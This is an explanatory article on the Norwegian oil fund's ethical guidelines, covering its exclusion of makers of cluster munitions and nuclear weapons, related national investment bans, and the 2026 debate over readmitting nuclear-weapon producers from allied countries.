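# Controversial-weapons exclusions, the Norwegian oil fund's "unacceptable risk" standard, and frontier AI developers

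## What is the Norwegian oil fund, and who decides what it may own?

The Norwegian Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG), or oil fund, invests the Norwegian state's income from oil and gas. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (state-owned investment fund) and invests only outside Norway, mostly in shares. Since December 2004 it has had ethical guidelines that exclude some companies. Some of these exclusions are common among investors, such as the one for companies that make cluster munitions. A more unusual rule allows the fund to exclude a company, whatever it makes, if there is an unacceptable risk that it contributes to a serious wrong such as forced labour or severe environmental damage. Because this rule is based on risk and doesn't name any product, it could in principle apply to companies in industries its drafters never considered, including those that now build the most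 capable AI systems.

### The money

The Norwegian state transfers its net cash flow from petroleum to the fund, and each year it withdraws enough to cover the part of its budget that other income does not. In practice, it moves only the difference, depositing money when petroleum income exceeds what the budget uses and withdrawing money when it falls short. A fiscal rule ties spending from the fund, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation, currently estimated at 3 percent a year, so that later generations also benefit from the oil. The fund has "pension" in its name because it is meant to help cover the state's pension costs. According to the *Executive summary* of the government's March 2026 white paper on the fund, transfers from the fund will pay for about 27 percent of the central government budget in 2026.

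Most of the fund's present value comes from investment returns, not oil. By the end of June 2026, the state had deposited 6,285 billion kroner since the first payment in 1996, and the investments had earned 15,210 billion, according to *The investments*, part of the half-year report by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a news item by Norway's public broadcaster, NRK. That is about 2.3 trillion dollars, by the conversion in *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026), a report in the Austrian magazine *trend*.

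At the end of 2025 the fund held shares in 7,201 companies from around 70 countries, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*. Two years earlier it held shares in 8,859. The stakes are mostly small. Together they make up almost 1.5 percent of all shares in the world's listed companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief*.

The fund's manager selects few of these companies individually. It stays close to a benchmark index, a standard portfolio of thousands of shares and bonds set by the Ministry of Finance. A large listed company therefore tends to enter the fund by default, and ethical rules work mostly by removing companies. The fund's shareholdings are also concentrated by region and sector. At the end of 2025, North American companies made up a fifth of those in the fund but 57 percent of the value of its shareholdings. In mid-2026, technology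 companies accounted for nearly a third of the shareholdings' value.

### Four bodies

Until November 2025, four bodies shared responsibility for the ethical limits on what the fund could own. The Storting, Norway's parliament, had passed the law that governs the fund and endorsed the main features of the ethical rules. The Ministry of Finance, which is formally responsible for the fund, issued the rules and could amend them. The Council on Ethics, an independent body, looked for companies that fell under the rules and advised on what to do about them. Norges Bank, the central bank, decided each case. It also manages the fund through its division Norges Bank Investment Management.

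Ministers and parliament set the general rules and the level of financial risk, but Norges Bank invests and votes without instructions from the Ministry on individual holdings. The Norwegian government wants this separation because foreign states might otherwise treat the fund as an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. It also insists that the fund is not a tool for any political purpose other than long-term saving. The fund's objective is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, and responsible management has to fit within that objective.

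The Council has five members. The Ministry appoints them to four-year terms from nominations by Norges Bank, so the Bank proposes the people who will advise it. The members during 2025 were a former chief executive of the industrial company Norsk Hydro, a lawyer from the oil company Equinor, a plant ecologist, a former deputy governor of Norges Bank and a specialist in the law of war. A secretariat of nine prepares the cases. The budget for 2025 was 20.3 million kroner, or roughly one krone for every million kroner in the fund.

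The Council usually found cases by monitoring news, databases and reports from organisations, though Norges Bank could also ask it to take up a company. The Council sent the company questions and, if it planned to recommend action because of the company's conduct, a draft for comment. It then gave the Bank its recommendation and reasons. When the Bank published its decision, the Council published the recommendation, so that outsiders could compare the two.

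In 2025 the Council on Ethics had 363 companies under assessment but issued only 19 recommendations, 17 of them for exclusion. The Bank did not always follow the Council's advice. From 2015 to 2025 it put seven companies under observation, a milder measure, after the Council had recommended excluding them, according to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

### What the rules cover

The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022), the last full version before the interim rules of 2025, contain two kinds of criteria. Product-based criteria apply to a company because of what it makes. Conduct-based criteria apply when there is an unacceptable risk that a company contributes to, or is itself responsible for, a serious breach of a fundamental ethical norm named in the guidelines (a "norm violation").

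Three groups of products lead to a ban:

- weapons that violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use, together with their key components. The guidelines name biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, non-detectable fragments, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions
- tobacco
- cannabis for recreational use.

This counts whether the company does it directly or through a firm it controls, and for weapons, development counts as well as production.

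The product-based criteria also cover thermal coal, the coal that power stations burn, but with numerical thresholds. A mining company or power producer falls under the rule if it gets at least 30 percent of its income from thermal coal, bases at least 30 percent of its operations on it, mines more than 20 million tonnes of it a year, or can generate more than 10,000 megawatts from it. A company that crosses a threshold is not automatically excluded, because the Bank must also give weight to its plans, such as closing coal plants or building renewable ones.

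The conduct-based criteria cover eight kinds of norm violation:

- serious or systematic human rights violations
- serious violations of the rights of individuals in war or conflict
- sales of weapons to states at war that use them in serious and systematic breach of the international rules on the conduct of hostilities
- sales of weapons or military equipment to states whose government bonds are subject to investment restrictions in the fund's mandate
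- severe environmental damage
- greenhouse gas emissions that are unacceptable for the company as a whole
- gross corruption or other serious financial crime
- other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms.

The last item makes the list open-ended. In 2025 the Council used it to look into serious breaches of animal welfare, which none of the other seven items mentions.

The two kinds of rule also differ in force. For weapons, tobacco and cannabis, the guidelines state that the fund "shall not be invested" in the producers. For conduct, companies only "may be excluded", and the coal rule is permissive in the same way. The Council on Ethics gives two reasons why the conduct rules don't make exclusion mandatory: engagement with the company was preferred, and the portfolio was too large to realistically expect anyone to identify and assess every company that might fall under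 the rules.

In practice, once the Council had established that a company made cigarettes, exclusion followed almost automatically. Some products were harder to define, such as which of a nuclear weapon's hundreds of components count as key ones, but settling the definition normally decided the case. In conduct cases, by contrast, the Council had to judge whether the risk was unacceptable, and Norges Bank then had its own discretion over whether to act and how. The conduct criteria concern violations that are continuing or may occur in future. Past wrongdoing alone is not enough, for reasons that go back to the committee that designed the system in 2003.

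### Three measures

The fund may not hold an excluded company's shares or bonds, although the coal rule makes an exception for recognised green bonds, which finance environmental projects. Norges Bank keeps a public list of excluded companies. The Council reviews the list every year and recommends readmitting companies when the grounds for their exclusion no longer exist. Twenty companies came off the list this way between 2015 and 2025.

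Observation is a period of monitoring, normally four years, during which the fund keeps its holding. The Bank uses it mainly when it is unclear whether the grounds for exclusion exist or how the risk will develop. Of the 12 observations that ended between 2015 and 2025, two led to exclusion. In the other ten, the risk was no longer unacceptable.

Active ownership means the fund keeps its shares and tries to change the company through dialogue and voting. Norges Bank does this across the whole portfolio, usually with no suspicion of a norm violation. In the first half of 2026 it voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings and held 2,058 meetings with companies. Before excluding a company on the Council's advice or putting it under observation, the Bank had to consider whether using its ownership rights would be a better way to reduce the risk. The Council could recommend only exclusion or observation,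 but the Bank chose engagement instead for ten of the companies on which the Council issued such advice between 2015 and 2025.

At the end of 2025, 115 companies were excluded on the Council's advice and nine were under observation. Norges Bank had excluded another 65 under the coal rule on its own initiative and had 11 more under observation. That makes 180 exclusions, about one for every 40 companies in the portfolio. The coal rule has produced more exclusions than any other criterion, perhaps because it has numerical thresholds that the Bank can apply without the Council.

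### From 2003 to 2026

In the autumn of 2002 the government appointed a committee, led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver, to propose ethical guidelines for the fund, then called the Government Petroleum Fund. The Graver Committee presented its report on 25 June 2003, parliament endorsed the proposals, and the guidelines took effect on 1 December 2004, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007).

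Norges Bank has decided on exclusions since 1 January 2015. The coal and climate criteria were added in 2016. A larger revision followed in 2021, after a second official committee, the Mestad Committee, reported in 2020. The revision added criteria on weapons sales to states at war and on cannabis, widened the corruption criterion to include other serious financial crime, and extended the exclusions to companies that make delivery systems for nuclear weapons, such as submarines.

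On 7 November 2025 the Ministry replaced the guidelines with interim ones, which keep the criteria but stop the Council from recommending exclusion. The same day, the government appointed a third committee, chaired by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem. The Gjedrem Committee submitted its report on 15 October 2026, according to its official page on the Norwegian government's website, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). The committee proposes that the Council keep assessing risk but that Norges Bank alone decide what measure to take, normally trying active ownership first, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). The interim guidelines remain in force until parliament decides what should replace them.

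## Why do investors refuse to own makers of cluster munitions?

Cluster munitions are the clearest example of how the fund's product-based criteria work, and many other investors also refuse to finance them. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket, missile or shell that holds many smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. It usually opens in the air and scatters them over a wide area, so that an army can hit spread-out troops and vehicles without aiming at each one.

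Cluster munitions endanger civilians both during an attack and long after it. Their bomblets fall on everyone in the area, including residents. Many fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines until someone finds and destroys them. The American M26 rocket, for example, carried 644 bomblets, so twelve rockets released 7,728. The Pentagon estimated that about 16 percent of such bomblets failed in the 1991 Gulf War. At that rate, twelve rockets leave about 1,236 live bomblets across 12 to 24 square kilometres, according to the Advisory Council on Ethics' *Recommendation on Exclusion of Cluster Weapons from the Government Petroleum Fund* (2005). That is roughly 50 to 100 per square kilometre, which often makes the land unusable for farming until it is cleared like a minefield.

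In 2005, the Council found that producers often put the bomblets' failure rate at 2 to 5 percent, while people who clear the duds often reported 10 to 30 percent. The dispute has continued over the shells that the United States has sent to Ukraine since 2023. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by a network of campaign groups, reports that US officials put the shells' failure rate below 2.35 percent but keep the test data classified, and that older data for the same bomblets show 6 to 14 percent. Even a low failure rate leaves many duds, because the weapon releases so many bomblets. At 2 percent, those twelve rockets would leave about 155. If every bomblet worked, they would still explode wherever they happened to land.

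Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87 percent of those whose status was recorded were civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The recorded total for 2024 was 314. Attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties and leftover bomblets caused 117, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Ukraine alone had 927 casualties. Leftover bomblets go on killing and injuring people for decades. Laos recorded new casualties in 2025, more than 50 years after the bombing there stopped.

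### The "normal use" test

The fund's test for weapons is whether they "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use". These principles come from the law of war. The principle of distinction requires fighters to direct their attacks only at military targets, not at civilians. A second principle bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning worse injuries than the military purpose requires. This helps explain why the fund's list includes blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body, which are objectionable even when they hit only soldiers.

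For cluster munitions, the Council relied mainly on the principle of distinction. It also mentioned proportionality, which requires weighing potential suffering against potential military advantage.

The words "normal use" distinguish weapons that are unacceptable by design from weapons that are unacceptable only when misused. A soldier can fire a rifle into a crowd, but can also aim it at an armed opponent, so making rifles is not grounds for exclusion. A cluster munition that works exactly as intended still scatters explosives over a wide area, and in practice leaves some of them behind. The Council therefore does not need to know who buys the weapon or how they use it. A company that makes cluster munitions fails the test even if it sells them only to Norway's democratic allies.

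By contrast, the buyer's behaviour is decisive under the conduct-based criterion for weapons sales to states at war. The deliveries must also be continuing or recent, and the weapons must be of a type that can specifically target civilians. In 2024 and 2025 the Council on Ethics examined companies in the fund that had sold weapons used in Gaza. It recommended no exclusions under this criterion, mainly because the deliveries had stopped or were of items the criterion did not cover, according to its *Work under the various criteria*.

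The product test is easier to apply partly because the guidelines name the weapons it covers. Autonomous weapons are not on the list, although the Mestad Committee proposed adding them in 2020.

### The exclusions of 2005

In its recommendation of 16 June 2005, the Council acknowledged that international law placed no specific restrictions on cluster munitions. It argued that using them could still be unethical, because their wide spread made civilian casualties hard to avoid during an attack and the duds endangered civilians afterwards. The Graver Committee's report and parliament's treatment of it had already placed cluster munitions among the weapons the fund should avoid, so the Council mainly had to find out who made them and which parts counted.

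The Council compared the fund's portfolio with information from the defence publisher Jane's, humanitarian organisations, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and a British screening firm. It then had Norges Bank ask the companies in writing whether they made, or planned to make, cluster munitions or their key components. Three of the seven companies it later named confirmed their involvement by letter. The other four did not reply, so the Council relied on their websites, Jane's or both.

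| Company | Product | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | Fuses for bomblets | Company's letter |
| L3 Communications | Fuses and percussion caps | Company's letter |
| Raytheon | A glide weapon that carries bomblets | Company's website, Jane's |
| Lockheed Martin | M26 rockets with 644 bomblets each | Company's website, Jane's |
| Alliant Techsystems | Bombs with 202 bomblets each | Jane's |
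| EADS (now Airbus) | Half of a joint venture making mortar shells with bomblets | Company's letter |
| Thales | The other half of the joint venture | Company's website |

The Ministry of Finance, which still made the decisions then, accepted the advice within two weeks. It gave Norges Bank until 31 August to sell and announced the exclusions on 2 September, after the Bank had sold almost 2.2 billion kroner in shares and bonds, according to the Ministry's *A Further Eight Companies Excluded from the Petroleum Fund* (2005). The Ministry counted eight companies because it also excluded a subsidiary through which EADS issued bonds.

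The Council deliberately left out a type of American bomb that held at most ten submunitions, which were designed to seek out armoured vehicles and detonate only when they hit one. It did not consider these bombs to breach humanitarian principles, because it thought that so few submunitions posed a rather limited risk to civilians and that makers could fit them with better fuses.

The exemption did not last. In 2008 the Council recommended excluding Textron, as its list of recommendations on *Cluster munitions* shows. Textron made the exempted type of bomb, which the Cluster Munition Coalition classes as a cluster munition. That year, states agreed on a treaty that defines a cluster munition as a conventional weapon designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, with some exceptions. Before the treaty, the Council had to judge for itself whether a design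 was indiscriminate. The seven exclusions show that an ethical test can work without a treaty, but the treaty gave the Council and other investors a common definition.

At the end of 2025, only two companies, Textron and the South Korean manufacturer Poongsan, were on the exclusion list for cluster munitions, according to the Council on Ethics' *Observation and exclusion of companies*. Several of the seven companies on the list in 2005 had stopped making cluster munitions but remained excluded over nuclear weapons.

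### Why any production counts

The 2005 cases also show how strict the rule is. General Dynamics and L3 made parts, not whole weapons. EADS and Thales each owned half of the firm that made the shells. All four were still excluded, because the rule sets no minimum share of revenue. A 30 percent threshold, like the one for coal, would probably have spared most or all of the seven companies, since they were large groups with many other products.

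The size of the fund's stake doesn't matter either. Its shares in Poongsan were worth only 8 million kroner when it sold them in November 2006, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. The finance minister, Kristin Halvorsen, explained that Norway "cannot participate in the funding of this type of production".

Investors are this strict because they want to avoid complicity. In its report, which the Norwegian government published in English as *The Petroleum Fund*, the Graver Committee argued that a shareholder can reasonably be thought to contribute to what a company produces, and less clearly to how the company behaves. It also noted that an ethics based on duties rules out some investments regardless of their other consequences. If owning part of a company means contributing to a weapon that nobody should make, the contribution may be smaller when the weapon brings in only 1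 percent of revenue, but it is still unacceptable.

Coal is different because the harm comes from the total amount that power stations burn, and a power company can replace its coal plants gradually. It therefore makes sense to set a limit and consider the company's plans. The absolute limits on tonnage and generating capacity also cover very large producers, even if coal is only a small part of their business.

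Campaigners usually give another reason for refusing to invest, which is to deprive producers of capital. Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign against the financing of cluster munitions, wants governments to help do this. The Graver Committee was more doubtful about such effects, because buying shares or bonds does not normally change a company's cash flow directly. If another investor buys the shares the fund sells, the producer has as much capital as before, but the fund has still ended its own part in the production. Norway's weapons rule is based on avoiding complicity, so it doesn't depend on whether exclusion hurts the company.

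A zero-tolerance screen is also cheap to run and predictable. A consultant checks the portfolio for the listed products and reports possible cases to the Council. A producer's human rights record, its promises and the chances of persuading it to change do not matter. The fund's original guidelines even used separate terms, "negative screening" for weapons makers and "exclusion" for companies with unacceptable conduct.

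The disadvantage is that the screen does not account for how much harm a company does. A firm that makes fuses for a few hundred bomblets is excluded, while one that sells large numbers of ordinary bombs to a brutal army passes the product test. The Council can act against the second firm only under the more demanding conduct rules.

It can also be hard to say which parts of a cluster munition are "key components". A cluster munition consists of a canister and bomblets, which contain explosives, fuses, opening mechanisms and sometimes guidance systems. In 2005 the Council treated bomblets, specially designed canisters and fuses as key components, and thought that guidance systems could be too. It declined to draw up a complete list because the designs varied too much.

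### Does the treaty forbid investment?

States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. It took effect on 1 August 2010 and now has 112 full members. Another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. Members may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. They have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, which held nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing about 179 million bomblets. Nobody has confirmed any use by a member since 2008.

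The convention does not mention investment, but Article 1 also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits, including production. Campaigners argued as early as 2007 that financing a producer is a form of assistance, because investors actively choose a company based on a clear assessment of it and its plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009).

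One reasonable objection to this reading is that the treaty binds states, not banks or pension funds. Another is that someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous shareholder, not the manufacturer. This second objection doesn't apply to loans or to newly issued shares and bonds, which do give the company money. The case for calling an investment "assistance" is therefore strong for a loan to a producer and weaker for a small shareholding, especially one held through an index fund.

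The convention's members have never jointly decided whether it prohibits investment in makers of cluster munitions. Thirty-five states have said that it does or can be read that way, according to Stop Explosive Investments. But a government's opinion about a treaty does not by itself stop a private bank from lending to these companies. A country normally needs its own law to do that.

### National bans

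Belgium passed the first law against financing makers of cluster munitions in March 2007, over a year before states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018). The law defines financing as all forms of financial support, including credit, bank guarantees and the purchase of a company's securities for the investor's own account, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *States Banning Investments* (2014). It applies to foreign producers as well as Belgian ones, and provides for a public list of the companies concerned.

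By April 2026, twelve members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, about one in nine, had laws against investing in cluster munitions, according to a background paper from the convention (2026). They are Afghanistan, Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Spain and Switzerland. Norway, which hosted the convention's signing, is not among them, so its best-known ban on such investments is the ethical rule for its oil fund.

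These laws differ a good deal, as the summaries by Stop Explosive Investments and Human Rights Watch (2015) show:

- Ireland's ban covers public money, whether invested directly or indirectly. If a company starts making cluster munitions after the state has invested in it, the state must sell.
- The Netherlands forbids investment in companies that produce, sell or distribute essential parts of the weapon, or that have subsidiaries which do.
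- Italy makes it a crime to give financial assistance to the development, production, acquisition, storage or transfer of cluster munitions or their parts.
- Spain bans both financing and advertising.

The same investment can therefore be illegal in one country and legal in its neighbour. Ireland's ban, for example, covers only public money, so it doesn't apply to private banks. Campaigners want laws that cover every producer and every type of investment, and that assign someone to monitor compliance. Without monitoring, a ban depends on investors checking their own holdings.

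Many financial companies have adopted their own policies. *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018), a survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists the insurers AXA and Aviva and the banks Barclays and BNP Paribas among institutions whose policies could be improved. Policies with gaps often fail to cover money that a bank manages for clients, or index funds, where the investor does not choose each company. The Norwegian fund's rule makes no exception for companies that enter the fund through its index.

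### Pressure on the ban since 2025

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. It had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, but after Russia invaded Ukraine and used them widely there, its government wanted a full range of defensive weapons. Lithuania also complained that no other state in its region had joined the convention after it did. More than 47 states expressed regret or concern. Within a month, Lithuania and four other EU members announced that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines.

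Lithuania's case is the most serious challenge to the reasoning behind the exclusions because it is about proportionality. If a small country cannot otherwise stop a much larger army, the weapon's military advantage may be greater than the Council assumed in 2005. Lithuania also promised to choose advanced munitions with self-destruct features, which should leave fewer duds.

The evidence for that technical solution is weak. The Council noted in 2005 that even bomblets with self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanisms often failed, and the secrecy around the American test data makes newer claims hard to check. Better fuses also don't reduce how far the bomblets spread, which matters most when defenders fire at an enemy in or near their own towns. In September 2024 the convention's members maintained that the humanitarian harm outweighs any perceived military usefulness.

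Production is increasing again in countries outside the treaty. The 2026 edition of the *Monitor* found evidence of new production in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Israel's last known manufacturer said in 2020 that it had stopped, but the country has resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense, according to Mines Action Canada. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026*.

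None of this changes the Norwegian rule. The guidelines name cluster munitions without referring to the convention, and the fund excluded producers before the convention existed. A company that starts making cluster munitions today would fail the test even if its home country had never joined the convention or had just left it.

The European Union ties its rules for investors more closely to treaties. Its disclosure rules for financial products define "controversial weapons" as antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Many fund managers must report how much they have invested in companies that make or sell these weapons. The EU's climate benchmarks, which are indices for low-carbon investing, must exclude companies involved in them. Guidelines from the EU's securities regulator apply the same exclusion to funds with words such as "sustainable" or "ESG"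 in their names.

In June 2025, as part of a package meant to make it easier to invest in defence, the European Commission adopted an amendment that replaces "controversial" with "prohibited" weapons in the benchmark rules. The new term covers the same four kinds of weapon and refers to treaties to which most EU countries belong. The Commission wanted to reassure investors that they could hold other arms manufacturers, including makers of nuclear weapons, without breaking these rules. Cluster munitions still count as prohibited after Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention banning them, because 19 of the 27 EU countries are full members.

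## Should a fund own companies that make nuclear weapons?

At the end of 2025, the Norwegian fund's exclusion list had 14 companies on it for nuclear weapons and two for cluster munitions. Yet investors agree much less about excluding companies over nuclear weapons than over cluster munitions. The EU leaves nuclear weapons off its list of prohibited weapons, and in October 2026 the Gjedrem Committee proposed letting the fund own most of the 14 companies again.

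### Legal for some states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

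In 2017, 122 states adopted a second treaty at the United Nations, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its members may not make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else do so. The treaty binds only the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and Norway, a NATO member that relies on the alliance's nuclear weapons for protection, has not joined.

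Nuclear weapons seem to be a clear case under the fund's "normal use" test. A warhead that works as intended over a city kills residents and soldiers alike through blast, heat and radiation. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A small warhead fired at warships in mid-ocean might kill no civilians, but an army could also fire cluster munitions at tanks in an empty desert, and the Council on Ethics never treated that possibility as a reason to spare their makers.

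A more serious objection is that the normal use of nuclear weapons may be deterrence, which doesn't require killing anyone. Governments keep these weapons to deter attacks, and no state has detonated one in war since 1945. But a threat deters only if the state can carry it out, so the manufacturer has to build a weapon that would destroy its target. The same argument could also be made for cluster munitions, which Lithuania wants for its defence and would presumably be glad never to fire.

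The Graver Committee also cited Norwegian policy as a reason for excluding nuclear weapons in 2003. Skurdal (2026) quotes the passage in *Politisering av fondet*, an editorial in the left-wing newspaper *Klassekampen*. The committee wrote that Norway did not have or want nuclear weapons, banned them from its territory in peacetime and worked for disarmament. It accepted that the nuclear powers held their weapons lawfully, for "very special historical reasons", but thought avoiding the producers would be consistent with Norway's long-standing policy.

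### Which parts count

For cluster munitions, the Council on Ethics could narrow the list of key components by looking for specially designed parts. The Council explains that this doesn't work for a nuclear weapon, because its hundreds of components are all necessary and tailored to it. Excluding every supplier would have been far-reaching and very difficult in practice, so the Council had to decide which components were "key". Until 2021, this was its main difficulty with the product-based criteria.

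In 2017 the Council hired a nuclear weapons expert to advise on the problem. The hardest case was delivery platforms, such as the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A submarine isn't part of the warhead, and the Council had not regarded building such systems as sufficient grounds for exclusion. But a missile submarine has little purpose without its missiles, and a country needs submarines to hide its nuclear weapons at sea.

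Experts can explain what a submarine contributes to a nuclear arsenal, but their expertise doesn't determine whether the company that builds it should count as a maker of nuclear weapons. The Mestad Committee considered that question, which then became a political one. The 2021 revision of the guidelines settled it by extending the weapons criterion to delivery systems.

The 14 companies on the Council on Ethics' list at the end of 2025 have very different roles in the nuclear weapons industry. BAE Systems builds Britain's missile submarines. Airbus and Safran jointly own the company that makes France's submarine-launched missiles. Honeywell runs a plant in Kansas City that makes non-nuclear parts for American warheads. Airbus earns most of its money from airliners, but the weapons rule still covers it because the rule sets no minimum share of revenue.

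### The proposed exception

The Gjedrem Committee would keep the general ban on producers of nuclear weapons but exempt some of them. To qualify, a company must be based in a country that is both a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an ally of Norway. Only the United States, Britain and France meet both conditions, as Tveitdal (2026) notes in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*. Russia and China are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty but not allies.

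The exception would cover nearly everyone on the current list:

| Home country | Companies excluded for nuclear weapons | Under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Boeing, BWX Technologies, Fluor, General Dynamics, Honeywell, Huntington Ingalls, Jacobs Solutions, L3Harris, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman | Allowed |
| Britain | BAE Systems | Allowed |
| France | Safran | Allowed |
| Registered in the Netherlands, run from France | Airbus | Depends on how the rule defines a company's home |
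| India | Larsen & Toubro | Still excluded |

The wording has a weakness in the case of Airbus, which is registered in the Netherlands, an ally but not a nuclear-weapon state. A strict reading based on legal registration would exclude Airbus but allow Safran, its partner in the same missile business. The committee probably doesn't intend this, and the Ministry of Finance could prevent it with a definition. But the same problem would arise for any German or Italian company that made key components for American or French weapons.

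Because the fund stays close to its benchmark index, most of these companies would probably return to the portfolio without anyone choosing them individually. They would still have to pass the conduct-based criteria.

In a press release quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026), the committee justifies the change by citing the new security situation and Norway's military build-up. It argues that NATO's nuclear umbrella has become more important and that the companies in question make "weapons that we need for our own protection".

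In January 2025, before the committee existed, the right-wing Progress Party and the Conservatives were already calling for the fund to be able to invest in nuclear weapons, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by the Norwegian branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN Norge). The Progress Party proposed that parliament lift the restriction on companies that make components for nuclear weapons. The Conservative party congress resolved that the fund should be able to invest in listed defence companies that matter for Norwegian and allied security. Both texts appear in *Argumentasjonsnotat Oljefondet* (2025), a briefing that argues for strengthening the nuclear exclusion.

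### Stoltenberg's "paradox"

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, who led NATO from 2014 to 2024, endorsed none of the committee's specific proposals when he received the report, but he made the main argument for this one. He called it a paradox that Norway belongs to an alliance whose strength depends on nuclear weapons while its fund cannot invest in "the companies that make NATO's nuclear deterrent credible", according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

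Norway also buys from these companies. Its air force flies Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighters, and in 2025 the government chose frigates that BAE Systems builds. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party called it meaningless that the fund cannot invest in British, French and American companies that Norway buys defence equipment from. The Conservatives' deputy leader, Henrik Asheim, agreed with Stoltenberg that the current practice is a paradox.

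This argument works well against anyone who thinks making nuclear weapons is always wrong but still wants their protection. If production is so wrong that Norway must not own a thousandth of a company involved in it, it is hard to see why Norway may rely on the weapons for its defence, which keeps the country involved even if the fund owns no shares.

It is less convincing as a reason to invest. A government can rely on nuclear deterrence because it sees no safer alternative, and still not want to earn money from it. Norway already relies on deterrence while keeping its distance from the weapons. It is in NATO but does not allow them on its soil in peacetime. Skurdal describes this as a balancing act and sees the exclusion as part of it. Nyhus (2026), in *No skal Noreg tene pengar på dommedagsvåpen*, a commentary for the broadcaster NRK, similarly argues that Norway has always been ambivalent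 about nuclear weapons, but that the plan to profit from them is new. The profit isn't new, however, because the fund owned such companies before it began excluding them.

Norway was already under NATO's nuclear umbrella when the Graver Committee recommended the exclusion, so the supposed paradox has existed since the rule began. Norway now thinks it needs that protection more, which might justify giving deterrence more weight but doesn't show that the original rule was inconsistent.

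Buying shares in these companies would also do little for Norway's defence, since it normally gives them no new money. Norway has been able to buy F-35s without the fund owning such shares.

*Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, from the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO), offers another reply by separating the state's role in defence and security policy from Norges Bank's role as an investor. On this view, the two can follow different rules without contradiction, much as a government may license a casino without putting pension money into it. Limi also appeals to a separation of roles, arguing that the fund should secure the welfare of future generations and not be "an instrument of foreign policy". But a rule that depends on which countries are Norway's allies brings foreign policy directly into the fund's guidelines. So did the original exclusion, which the Graver Committee justified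 by Norway's disarmament policy.

### The critics

The Norwegian Red Cross is mainly worried about the message the change would send. Its secretary general, Grete Herlofson, argued that investing would signal to the whole world that nuclear weapons are acceptable, and called this signal "life-threatening", according to Teknisk Ukeblad. Such an effect is hard to measure, but the concern has some force because Norway would be dropping a well-known exclusion after two decades. Other governments might notice that more than the same investments by a fund that had never had such a rule.

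Norwegian People's Aid (Norsk Folkehjelp), which has cleared mines and cluster munitions for decades, objects to distinguishing between allies and others. A landmine maims just as badly if an allied country made it, according to its campaign page on the proposal, *Det finnes grenser i krig*. The organisation's head, Raymond Johansen, a Labour politician and former mayor of Oslo, adds that it can clear mines, but that nothing is left to clear after an atomic bomb. He wants parliament to reject the proposal and confirm once and for all that the fund will not invest in nuclear weapons, according to Hammer's *Vil investere i atomvåpen* (2026).

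Beatrice Fihn, who accepted the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, also warned against the change. Kirkedam and Dingsøyr (2026) report her criticism in *Fredsprisvinner refser nye anbefalinger for oljefondet*, under an online headline about financing "the threat to commit mass murder of civilians". That wording challenges the defence based on deterrence, because if threatening to destroy a city is itself wrong, a weapon that nobody ever fires still has a wrongful normal use. Supporters of deterrence would reply that the threat is justified because it prevents war.

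In parliament, the parties largely split between left and right:

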